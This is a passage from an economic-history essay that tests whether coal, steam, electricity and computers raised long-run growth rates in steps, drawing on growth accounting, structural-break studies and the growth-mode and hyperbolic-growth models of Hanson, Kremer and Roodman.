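If labour and capital both grow by 1.5% a year, close to the British rate in 1800–30, they add 0.69 percentage points to output growth when land's weight is 0.54 and 1.07 points when it is 0.29. The lower weight therefore raises output growth by almost 0.4 points a year, with no change in productivity growth.

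This doesn't mean technology mattered less, because replacing horses and firewood with coal was itself a technical change. Energy use in England and Wales rose eightfold between 1750 and 1850, and by 1850 coal supplied 92% of it. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledged that coal's effect can be described as higher productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy, depending on how detailed the model is. The 16% a decade is arguably as relevant as the 5% to whether technology made growth jump, because it includes the effect of coal.

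The method allows productivity growth to change only twice, and Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one of those changes at 1810 rather than estimating its date. The model assumes steady growth within each period, so it cannot show whether the acceleration around 1810 was sudden or took fifty years. They estimated the other date, 1600, from the data, but it is uncertain. In the simple version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%.

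The model also keeps the importance of land constant until 1760, but coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700. If land had begun to matter less by then, some of the 2% growth per decade before 1800 also came from a change in the economy's structure. In that case, the underlying rate was lower, and the true jump ratio was probably higher than 2.5.

### One research project, several jump ratios

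Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021, 2023) released *When Did Growth Begin* in several versions, and the estimated rates changed each time. The June 2021 draft used a model with only land and labour. In it, they wrote that their results "support the notion that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary" and placed themselves nearer to Deane and Cole than to Crafts and Harley. By March 2023, they had added capital and the falling importance of land to the model, and the acceleration had shrunk to a doubling.

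| Version | Earlier growth per decade | Later growth per decade | Jump ratio | Productivity in 1850 (1500 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 draft | 4% (1600–1810) | 18% (from 1810) | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| March 2023 draft | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2025 article, main result | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–60) | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| 2025 article, land's importance fixed | 3% | 16% | 5.3 | – |
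| 2025 article, longer working year | 3% | 6% | 2.0 | – |

All five rows use essentially the same wages and population. The ratio ranges from 2 to more than 5 because the modelling choices differ, so a reader could pick a row with a jump in Wood's range as easily as one with a smaller jump. The main result is uncertain even within its own model, with 95% ranges of 1–4% a decade for the earlier rate and 3–8% for the later one.

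If Ye and colleagues had used the 2021 draft for their climate model, their ratio for the first industrial revolution would have been 4.5 instead of 2.5.

The versions do agree that productivity in England did not grow before about 1600, grew slowly for the next century and a half or more, and grew faster during the Industrial Revolution.

### Growth before the factories

Several kinds of evidence date the start of the change to the seventeenth century. Cambridge historians who have reconstructed occupations from parish registers and wills find a shift out of farming in the 1600s. In a 2018 study that Bouscasse and colleagues cite, Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimated that farming's share of workers was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. They also found that output per worker started to rise about then in farming, industry and services.

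By 1800 only about 40% of Englishmen worked on the land, according to Wrigley, compared with 65–80% in most of continental Europe. There were probably few more farm workers than in 1600, yet they fed a population more than twice as large, with few imports. Output per farm worker must have roughly doubled, mostly before steam engines were common.

In a 2015 book, Broadberry and colleagues found even earlier growth, with English GDP per head rising by about 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1700. This seems to contradict the estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600, but the two are partly compatible. Income per head can rise without any gain in productivity when there are fewer people on the same land, and one of the two fastest spells of growth in Broadberry's series came during the Black Death. The other came in the second half of the seventeenth century, when Bouscasse and colleagues also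 find growth. The working year also lengthened after the Black Death, which raised output per head but not output per day. The two accounts still differ about the years in between, but both show the economy growing long before 1760.

But an early start does not guarantee lasting growth. Wrigley compared England with the Netherlands, where about 40% of workers were in farming as early as the 1670s. By 1700, a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, a higher share than in England a century later. Then the Dutch economy stalled, and by 1800 the urban share had fallen below 30%. If English growth had stopped in 1760, historians would probably group it with the Dutch Golden Age as another period of growth that did not last.

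Wrigley argues that growth did not stop because coal freed Britain from the limit that land had placed on all earlier economies, which got their materials and energy from plants and animals. Bouscasse and colleagues' results fit this well. In their model, if land mattered as much as it did before 1760, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages about fourfold, after which population growth would use up any further gains. If land mattered only as much as it did in 1860, the same productivity growth would raise wages 18-fold. Faster invention was therefore only part of the change, because each invention also raised incomes more once land no longer limited them.

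### Fewer and smaller falls

Broadberry and Wallis separated the years when income per head rose from the years when it fell. They found that long-run growth improved mainly because income per head fell less often and by smaller amounts. Average growth in the years when it rose generally slowed over time.

Faster average growth, whatever its cause, makes years of decline rarer, which explains part of the pattern. If yearly growth varied randomly around an average of 0.15%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of about 3.5 percentage points, output would fall in 48% of years and rise by an average of 2.85% in the others, almost exactly the British figures for 1700–50. If the average rose to 1.2%, the British rate after 1830, and the swings stayed the same size, output would fall in only 37% of years. Better machines or better government could have raised the average,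 so the pattern does not show that technology had little effect.

In that case, though, good years would also improve, to an average rise of about 3.3%. Good years generally got slower instead, so the swings must have become smaller. If the standard deviation drops to 2.5 points, the average rise in a good year is about 2.5%. One possible reason for the smaller swings is political stability, which Broadberry and Wallis emphasise. Another is a smaller farm sector, which makes a bad harvest less damaging. Better records may also have removed some false swings. Broadberry and Wallis's finding describes well how average growth improved, and it rules out the idea that Britain simply began to have faster good years, but it does not separate the effects of institutions from those of technology.

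### Size, speed and date

Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series allows one more comparison, between total output and output per head.

| Period | GDP growth | Population growth | Growth of GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.63% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | 0.81% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.54% | 0.97% | 0.56% |
| 1801–30 | 1.69% | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| 1830–70 | 2.40% | 1.18% | 1.22% |

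GDP growth was 3.8 times as high in 1830–70 as in 1700–60, which is within Wood's three-to-fivefold range. But the increase came in four smaller rises over about seventy years, the largest of which, around 1780, was 1.9-fold. The transition lasted as long as the periods on either side of it, so it was not a step change. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) likewise described the change as a gradual acceleration, not a "take-off".

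Growth in output per head looks more like a sudden jump, but the jump came after 1830. Before then, nearly all the extra output went to supporting more people. Growth per head then rose from 0.25% to 1.22% a year, almost fivefold. That ratio depends partly on which single years begin and end each period. With ten-year averages, which smooth out good and bad years, growth per head rises from 0.42% to 1.20%, a ratio of 2.9. Either way, the rise came in the age of railways, after the dates usually given for the Industrial Revolution. Harley noted that Deane and Cole's own investment figures also break most sharply then, and not when the cotton-spinning machines appeared.

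Productivity growth did not settle at a steady new rate after 1830 either. According to Crafts, output per hour worked grew by 1.1% a year in 1830–56, 2.1% in 1856–73 and 1.1% in 1873–1913. TFP growth followed the same pattern, rising from 0.46% to 1.34% and then falling to 0.68%. Productivity growth therefore peaked a hundred years after the first factories, and had already slowed when electricity and the combustion engine arrived.

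## Did electricity, engines and computers each raise the growth rate?

After 1873, British productivity growth slowed and the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. A country at the frontier cannot speed up by copying others, so American growth is the best test of whether electricity, engines and computers each brought a jump in the growth rate.

American GDP per head has grown by close to 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, estimates that it rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices. Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023) reports that the 2% trend still fitted 150 years of data. The table gives Jones's averages, except for the 1929–50 figure, which is calculated from the others.

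| Period | Growth of US GDP per head | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% | – |
| 1929–50 | about 2.4% | 1.4 |
| 1950–73 | 2.50% | 1.0 |
| 1973–95 | 1.82% | 0.7 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% | 1.4 |
| 2001–07 | 1.72% | 0.7 |

No ratio is above 1.4. Growth rose after 1929, fell back in the 1970s, rose again in the late 1990s and fell back again.

Growth rose from 1.76% a year in 1870–1929 to 2.23% over the whole of 1929–2007, a ratio of 1.3. By 2007, this had made Americans about 43% richer than they would have been at the old rate. But a threefold jump would have meant growth of 5.3%, which would have raised income to 55 times its 1929 level by 2007, instead of the actual 5.6 times.

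### A forecast from 1929

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) fitted a constant growth rate to American GDP per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended the trend to 1987. The forecast for 1987 was only about 5% too high. In these data, growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had a large and lasting effect on the American growth rate, or several things did and their effects happened to cancel out. The number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially, as had several other things that theorists expected to raise growth, yet growth had not risen.

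Growth varies so much from year to year that even a forty-year average may differ noticeably from the underlying rate. Jones's 95% range for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so the underlying rate could have doubled without the test detecting it, though it could hardly have tripled.

The forecast is also near-perfect partly because of the choice of data and dates. With the newer figures in the table, extending the average growth rate of 1870–1929 to 2007 gives an income about 30% too low. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, called the constant trend only an approximation, with growth of 1.75% a year in 1870–1929 and 1.95% in 1950–94. The American data are therefore consistent with a modest rise in the growth rate some time between the wars, but not with anything near a three-to-fivefold jump.

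### Breaks at wars and the Depression

A structural break is a date at which a statistical test finds that the average growth rate of a series changed. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, looked for one in each of 16 rich countries, using annual GDP from as early as 1860 up to 1989. They tested every year as a possible break and kept the best-fitting one, allowing the level of output, its growth rate, or both to change.

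None of the breaks lines up with the spread of a technology. In 13 countries the break came with a war, and in Australia, Canada and the United States it came between 1925 and 1929. Typically, output fell sharply and then grew faster than before. Averaged over the 16 countries, growth per head after the break was nearly two and a half times the earlier rate, but countries differed widely:

| Country | Break in GDP per head | Growth before | Growth after | Jump ratio |
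|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1944 | 1.92% | 5.98% | 3.1 |
| Italy | 1939 | 1.42% | 4.26% | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1918 | 1.07% | 1.93% | 1.8 |
| United States | 1929 | 1.67% | 2.09% | 1.3 |
| Switzerland | 1944 | 1.53% | 1.53% | 1.0 |

For total American GDP, the best-fitting model has a one-time fall in 1929 and the same 3.5% growth rate on both sides of it.

All these countries had access to electricity and engines, so technology alone cannot explain why Japan's growth tripled and Switzerland's did not change. Ben-David and Papell found that the countries with the deepest falls in output had the largest increases in growth afterwards. Following the economist Mancur Olson, they suggested that upheaval breaks up the interest groups that stop an economy from using its resources well.

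Ben-David and Papell tested a simpler explanation, recovery from war damage, by leaving out the years each country took to return to its pre-war path. Growth per head was still more than twice the old trend rate.

That looks like a lasting step, but Japan's pre-war path was far below the American one, so after passing it Japan still had decades of foreign technology to adopt. The method also allowed only one break per country, so it averaged the post-war boom and the slowdown after 1973 into a single rate. Jones's 1995 paper found that growth trended downwards between 1950 and 1988 in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. In Japan it fell by about 0.18 percentage points a year, as one would expect if the country was running out of foreign technology to adopt.

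Economists still disagree about how to describe these histories. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, set out three possibilities for GDP per head: a single straight trend, a trend with one-off shifts in level, and a trend whose slope changes as well. Their tests on more than a century of data did not favour constant growth.

### Adding up what a technology contributed

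Steady growth does not show that electricity and computers did little. Growth might have fallen without them, as older technologies ran out. To find out how much each one contributed, economists use growth accounting, which gives a technology credit in two places:

contribution = (share of national income earned by its equipment × growth of that equipment per worker) + (share of output of the industry supplying it × TFP growth in that industry)

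The first part measures what other industries gain from having more of the equipment, and the second measures what the economy gains because the equipment, or the service it provides, gets cheaper to produce. Some economists add a third part for spillovers, gains that users make without paying for them, for instance by finding a better factory layout.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker in 1850–70, the peak of the steam age. Steam engines earned 1.2% of national income and steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and multiplying the two gives 0.06 points. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06. Railway profits were 2.1% of national income and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which adds 0.12. Railway output was 4% of GDP and its total factor productivity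 grew by 3.5% a year, which adds the remaining 0.14.

Even a major technology can add little to growth in its early decades because it earns a small share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, almost as fast as in 1850–70. But engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.004 percentage points to annual growth.

Crafts made the estimates for steam and, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), for electricity. The computing figures, from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, cover hardware, software and communications equipment.

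| Technology | Country and period | Contribution to growth, points a year | Spillovers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 | no |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 | no |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 | no |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 | no |
| Steam | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 | no |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | yes |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–29 | 0.98 | yes |
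| Computing | United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 | no |
| Computing | United States, 1991–95 | 0.87 | no |
| Computing | United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 | no |

Computing contributed more to growth in its weakest period than steam did in its strongest. Kishtainy takes this as a sign that societies have become better at exploiting new technology. The comparison somewhat favors computers, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality and nobody has done that for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to computing's contribution. Without it, computing would still be ahead of steam, but before 1995 it would be about level with electricity.

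These contributions are also gross, meaning they don't subtract the growth from whatever firms would have bought instead of computers. Without computers, growth would have been lower by less than the full 1.79 points. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, other kinds of equipment added 0.36 points a year in 1974–90 and only 0.17 in 1996–2001.

### Why steam came late

James Watt patented the improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830, Britain had just 160,000 steam horsepower, as much as its water wheels supplied, and steam engines were about 1.5% of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

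The main obstacle was cost. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, after engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold steam at high pressure. To produce the same amount of power, engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and those of the early twentieth century burned 2.

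In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, the published version of the study, Crafts (2004) dated steam's greatest effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Unmeasured spillovers are unlikely to change that. The famous textile machines of the eighteenth century were all designed for other sources of power. Crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton between 1830 and 1860 would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Later spillovers may have been larger, since better engines and steamships encouraged bigger factories and more specialised trade, but they would make steam's greatest effect even later.

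Steam also explains little of the acceleration in British growth. Output per hour grew one percentage point a year faster in 1856–73 than in 1830–56. Over roughly the same years, steam's contribution rose from 0.20 to 0.38 points, less than a fifth of the increase. Its contribution was too small and came too late to account for a jump in growth.

### Why the electric motor needed new factories

American factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used power.

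In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so each machine had to stand within reach of a shaft. When owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same shafts, so the building and the order of work did not change. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor.

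With unit drive, managers could place machines in the order the work required and move them when it changed. Factories no longer needed several storeys around an engine or heavy structures to hold the shafts, so firms could build light single-storey plants where materials were easier to move. These changes saved capital, but a firm had to rebuild to get the savings, and an owner with a sound steam-era factory had little reason to do so until it wore out.

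On the economist John Kendrick's older estimates, TFP in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 and by 5.3% in 1919–29, a jump ratio of more than ten. David and the economic historian Gavin Wright found that the industries that adopted unit drive fastest sped up the most. Their results imply that electric motors accounted for 2.4 of the 5.3 points. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so the spillover added 0.7 points to GDP growth, most of electricity's 0.98 in the table.

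Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) later found a much smaller effect in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, which rebuilt the American figures for 38 sectors between 1899 and 1941 and repeated the comparison with more industries. Motors were again linked to faster TFP growth in the 1920s, but this added only 0.16 points a year across the whole private economy. Including TFP growth in power stations and electrical machinery manufacturing raises electricity's contribution to 0.23 points, or about 14% of total TFP growth. Replacing the older estimate with this one and keeping the rest of Crafts's calculation roughly halves electricity's contribution in the 1920s, from 0.98 to about 0.46 points.

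Both studies support David's account of the delay, since they find the link between motors and productivity in the 1920s. They differ on whether electricity was the main cause of the decade's growth. The newer estimate, which covers more industries and uses better data on workers' education, suggests that it was not. Either way, the burst in manufacturing is a good example of a level effect, because growth fell well below 5% a year after the factories were rebuilt.

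### One big wave

The economist Robert Gordon argues that American productivity rose in one big wave and that nothing since has matched it. In Gordon's account, the wave came from four groups of inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: electricity, the internal combustion engine and what followed from it (such as motorways and supermarkets), chemicals and medicines, and entertainment and communications. Bakker and colleagues report Gordon's estimates of TFP growth, from which it is easy to work out growth in output per hour:

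| Period | TFP growth | Jump ratio | Output per hour | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% | – | 1.5% | – |
| 1920–70 | 1.89% | 4.1 | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 1970–2014 | 0.64% | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The fourfold rise in TFP growth after 1920 is within Wood's three-to-fivefold range, but it ended after fifty years. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of a step change, which must be permanent, although someone writing in 1965 would have had good reason to think it was.

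The wave is also much flatter in GDP per head, which is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person, because hours per person moved in the opposite direction to productivity growth. In Jones's figures, output per hour in private business grew by 3.3% a year in 1948–73, but GDP per head grew by only about 2.5%, partly because the baby boom added many people who were too young to work. From 1973 to 1990 output per hour grew by only 1.6% a year, but GDP per head grew by about 1.8%, as more women took paid jobs. The steady 2% growth in GDP per head is therefore partly a coincidence.

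Bakker and colleagues doubt that four groups of inventions explain the wave. They estimate that these inventions accounted for just under 40% of American TFP growth in 1899–1941. That figure includes all of the growth in wholesale and retail trade, which gained from bigger shops as well as from lorries and telephones. Without trade, the share is 21%. Including spillovers raises the inventions' share to about half in the 1920s and 56% in the 1930s. Trade, railways and farming, all long-established sectors, added the most to TFP growth over the whole period.

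Bakker and colleagues' figures also rise more gradually than Gordon's. TFP growth was 1.63% a year in 1919–29, 1.86% in 1929–41, 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. Each rate after the first is between 1.06 and 1.14 times the one before. It is hard to find a jump in this series, or to match one to a particular machine. Bakker and colleagues attribute the breadth of the growth to an educated workforce, strong competition and the readiness of American firms to scrap old equipment.

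The pattern is similar in other rich countries. The economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat found two productivity waves in 13 countries since 1890, a big one following electricity and engines and a small one following computers. The big wave reached the United States first, and Europe and Japan only after the Second World War, while the euro area largely missed the small one.

### The computer pickup and its end

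In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth picked up within a decade. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.54% a year in 1991–95 and by 2.43% a year in 1996–2001, about 1.6 times as fast. Computing's contribution to annual growth rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the total increase of 0.89 points.

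Computers are the clearest case in the record of a single technology raising a country's growth rate. Steam's contribution was always small, and electricity's depends heavily on how one estimates spillovers. Growth increased about twenty years after computers had become common in large firms, a shorter delay than for steam or electricity.

Faster growth in output per hour lasted about nine years. Fernald dates the slowdown to around 2003 or 2004, several years before the financial crisis. Growth then fell by about half, from 2.8% to 1.3% a year, and mismeasurement of digital goods does not explain the fall. Nine years at 2.8% instead of 1.54% left output per hour about 12% higher, which is a useful gain but not a lasting increase in the growth rate. Even at its best, growth in the late 1990s only returned to near its post-war pace. Jones gives 3.0% a year for private business in 1995–2000,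 compared with 3.3% in 1948–73, before most firms had a computer.

Computing contributed enough to have raised the growth rate permanently if the rest of the economy had kept contributing as much as before. A 2013 study by Oliner, Sichel and David Byrne, which Bakker and colleagues cite, found that the industries making computers and communications equipment added 0.43 points a year to American TFP growth between 1974 and 2012. Gordon's four groups of inventions added a similar 0.49 points in 1899–1941. But the rest of the economy added about 0.8 points in the earlier period and less than 0.4 in the later one. The two estimates differ in coverage, but the gap is wide. Computers seem to have offset some of the decline in older sources of growth, without raising the overall rate.

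### The frontier and the world

World growth has been far less steady than American growth. The table compares growth of GDP per head in Maddison's 2003 figures.

| Period | United States | Western Europe | Japan | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.82% | 1.33% | 1.48% | 1.30% |
| 1913–50 | 1.61% | 0.76% | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| 1950–73 | 2.45% | 4.05% | 8.06% | 2.92% |
| 1973–2001 | 1.86% | 1.88% | 2.14% | 1.41% |

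The jump ratio at 1950 is 1.5 for the United States, 3.3 for the world, 5.3 for Western Europe and 9.2 for Japan. The American growth rate rose by 0.8 percentage points and the Japanese rate by more than seven.

Both Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. Between 1950 and 1973, income per head rose from about 48% of the American level to 68% in Western Europe, and from about 20% to 68% in Japan. Their growth then fell to nearly the American rate, as one would expect once they had copied the easiest technology and long since replaced the bombed factories. Jones points out that machinery and buildings were extremely productive where war had destroyed most of them, and that American aid under the Marshall Plan helped pay for new ones.

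World output grew by 4.90% a year in 1950–73, and American output by 3.9%. If output in Western Europe and Japan had also grown by 3.9%, world output would have grown by about 4.4%. Catch-up in those two places therefore accounts for about half a percentage point, nearly half of the gap between world and American growth. The rest came from other countries, many of them poorer, whose populations were also growing faster than America's.

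After 1973, catch-up growth shifted to Asia. China's GDP per head grew by about 5.3% a year from 1973 to 2001. Without China, world output would have grown by about 2.7% a year instead of 3.05%. World GDP per head still grew more slowly than America's, because incomes rose little in Africa and Latin America, the former Soviet economies shrank, and population grew fastest in poor countries.

ARK claims that growth stepped up from 0.6% to 3%, but a large part of the 3% came from poorer countries adopting technology that already existed. Although new technology made this catch-up possible, its speed depends on how far behind a country starts and whether its institutions let it copy. Fast world growth in 1950–73 is therefore weak evidence that any invention of the time made the technological frontier advance faster.

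### The case for a jump around 1870

Brad DeLong puts the great change at 1870, when by his estimates the growth rate rose tenfold. In *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, he estimates that the value of the stock of human knowledge grew by 0.004% a year before 6000 BC, 0.03% from then until 1500, 0.2% from 1500 to 1870, and 2% since.

DeLong gives five causes of the growth since 1870: the market economy, modern science, governments competent enough to support growth, globalisation, and the industrial research laboratory and modern corporation, which connected science to the market. The laboratory is the most relevant to the question of jumps, because a lasting rise in the growth rate requires a change in how people find ideas, and laboratories that routinely produce inventions could bring one about. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues similarly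 that the essence of Britain's industrial revolution, a century earlier, was a new method of invention whose effects came in the long run.

The productivity figures give DeLong some support. American TFP grew by 1.3% a year in 1899–1941, far faster than in most of the nineteenth century, according to Bakker and colleagues, while British TFP growth had never exceeded 0.8% a year during or after the Industrial Revolution. World GDP per head grew 2.4 times as fast in 1870–1913 as in 1820–70. The faster growth has continued, with interruptions, for a century and a half, which is longer than any technology takes to spread. The case for a permanent rise in the growth rate is therefore stronger for 1870 than for 1920, 1950 or 1995.

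The tenfold ratio is much harder to defend, because DeLong's period from 1500 to 1870 combines three slow centuries with the decades in which Britain industrialised. In Jones's figures for the rich countries of Western Europe and the United States together, GDP per head grew by 0.15% a year in 1500–1820, 1.24% in 1820–1900 and 1.94% in 1900–2006. The growth rate thus rose about eightfold between the first two periods and 1.6-fold between the last two, so the big jump came early in the nineteenth century. In Maddison's figures, American growth per head rose from 1.34% a year in 1820–70 to 1.82% in 1870–1913, a ratio of 1.4. Much of the jump in the world average after 1870 came from growth spreading to more countries, not from faster growth in the leading ones.

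Research laboratories may also have come too late to explain it. Bakker and colleagues note that even between the wars, industrial research was concentrated in a few sectors, chiefly chemicals, electrical machinery, rubber and petroleum. Trade, railways and farming contributed more to American productivity growth.

In the Marginal Revolution post *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, the economist Tyler Cowen accepted DeLong's date of 1870 but was puzzled that growth over the next fifty years seemed mediocre, when people woke up at the end of them to "an entirely different world". He sided with "the reality, not with the numbers" and wondered whether anyone can measure a series of such large changes.

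Price indexes miss much of the value of new goods, but for American growth to have tripled in 1870, from 1.34% to 4%, the official figures would have to understate the rise in income between 1870 and 1929 by a factor of about 3.6. DeLong's own correction for new goods is a factor of four over the two centuries since 1800, so nearly all of it would have to fall within those 59 years.

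## Does long-run growth look like steps, a smooth curve or a straight line?

Writers who compare average growth before and after a date must choose that date. Several economists have instead fitted a single equation to the whole record. They have favoured three kinds of equation, which describe much the same past but differ in how the growth rate behaves between one great change and the next.

| Description | Equation | What the growth rate does |
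|---|---|---|
| Steps | output = a sum or blend of exponentials | stays steady, then jumps |
| Curve | growth rate = s × output^B, with B above zero | rises as the economy grows |
| Line | next year's productivity = this year's + b | falls, except at rare breaks |

### Steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the past two million years into growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth under one way of life. The numbers below come from the May 2000 revision.

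Hanson first added the modes together:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here each d is a mode's doubling time and each a is its starting size. The total's growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their current sizes. A fast-growing mode therefore has little effect on the total's growth rate while it is small, but largely determines it later.

The best sum has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, so the growth rate jumps by factors of about 270, 15 and 4. The last jump is within Wood's three-to-fivefold range, but Hanson could not match the 58-year mode to any way of life. That mode seems to slow the equation's change from farming to industry, which a simple sum of two modes would complete too quickly.

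Hanson preferred a blend, which has a setting for the speed of each change:

output = (X^a + Z^a)^(1/a)

X is the old mode and Z the new one. If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher a makes the change sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson's best fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth rate | Became the largest mode | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2,000,000 BC | – |
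| Farming | 909 years | 0.076% | about 4900 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | about 150 |

The best-known model of history as steps therefore has jumps at least thirty times as large as Wood's rule allows.

The value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson sees a high value as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and a low value as a sign that the two help each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better methods, so the two grew side by side for a long time.

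The growth rate of the blend is also a weighted average, with weights X^a and Z^a, so we can calculate how long each change takes. Farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, which is 68 of its doubling times. On Hanson's best fit, the change to industry is therefore only half complete and far from a sudden step. Some of this slowness may come from geography, because the world total combines countries such as Britain, Japan and China, which industry reached at very different dates.

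The figure of 11.6% for industry is an extrapolation, since the world economy has never sustained growth that fast. Hanson's blend implies average growth of about 5.4% a year for 2000–19, but the actual rate was about 3.7%. Hanson used DeLong's preferred output series, which includes a correction for new goods, but adding that correction's 0.7 points to the actual rate still gives only about 4.4%. If the world's industrial rate is 3.7%, the jump from farming was about 50-fold.

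The hunting rate depends on a few very rough population figures. Hanson's figure of ten thousand people two million years ago comes from genetic studies, which estimate how many ancestors bred, not how many people were alive. Another figure, half a million people around 750,000 BC, seems to be a mistake, because the area and density behind it multiply to nearly ten million, as Roodman (2020) found in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Whichever figures are right, growth averaged over two million years must have been close to zero. But the radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest that forager populations doubled about every 1,700 years after the last ice age. In that case, farming only doubled the growth rate.

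Hanson predicts an economy that doubles about every two weeks, assuming that the next jump will be about as large as the last ones. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the new mode would have arrived by 1996, so it was already overdue when he made the calculation. In the final version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

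### A curve that reaches infinity

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that world population had grown faster than exponentially, with its growth rate rising as the population rose. They fitted an equation to 2,000 years of data, and according to it population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave a reason for such a pattern. Kremer started from a Malthusian economy, where population growth equals technology growth divided by β, land's share of output. Kremer added that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore grows faster when there are more people:

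technology growth = c × N

Here N is population and c is a constant. Putting the two together gives:

population growth = (c/β) × N

With k = c/β, the population grows by kN² people each year, so 1/N falls by the constant amount k every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

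Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with a more general equation:

growth rate = s × output^B

Kremer's simple case has B equal to 1. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Any B above zero leads to infinity, and the time remaining is easy to calculate:

years to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's model also has random shocks, which have lasting effects because they change the size of the economy and so its later growth rate. In some simulated histories the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it has not done so by AD 5000. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman reads this result as a sign that the economy is less stable over the long run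 than standard growth theory implies, and does not expect output to become infinite.

Actual output mostly lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this comparison covers twelve thousand years and an enormous range of output, so it can hide large errors in the growth rate. The next table uses the simple curve, without random shocks, that Roodman drew in an essay for Open Philanthropy. Each prediction starts from the actual size of the economy at the beginning of the period.

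| Period | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.5% | 0.93% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.6% | 2.11% |
| 1913–50 | 1.1% | 1.82% |
| 1950–73 | 1.6% | 4.90% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.4% | 3.05% |
| 2000–19 | 5.6% | 3.7% |

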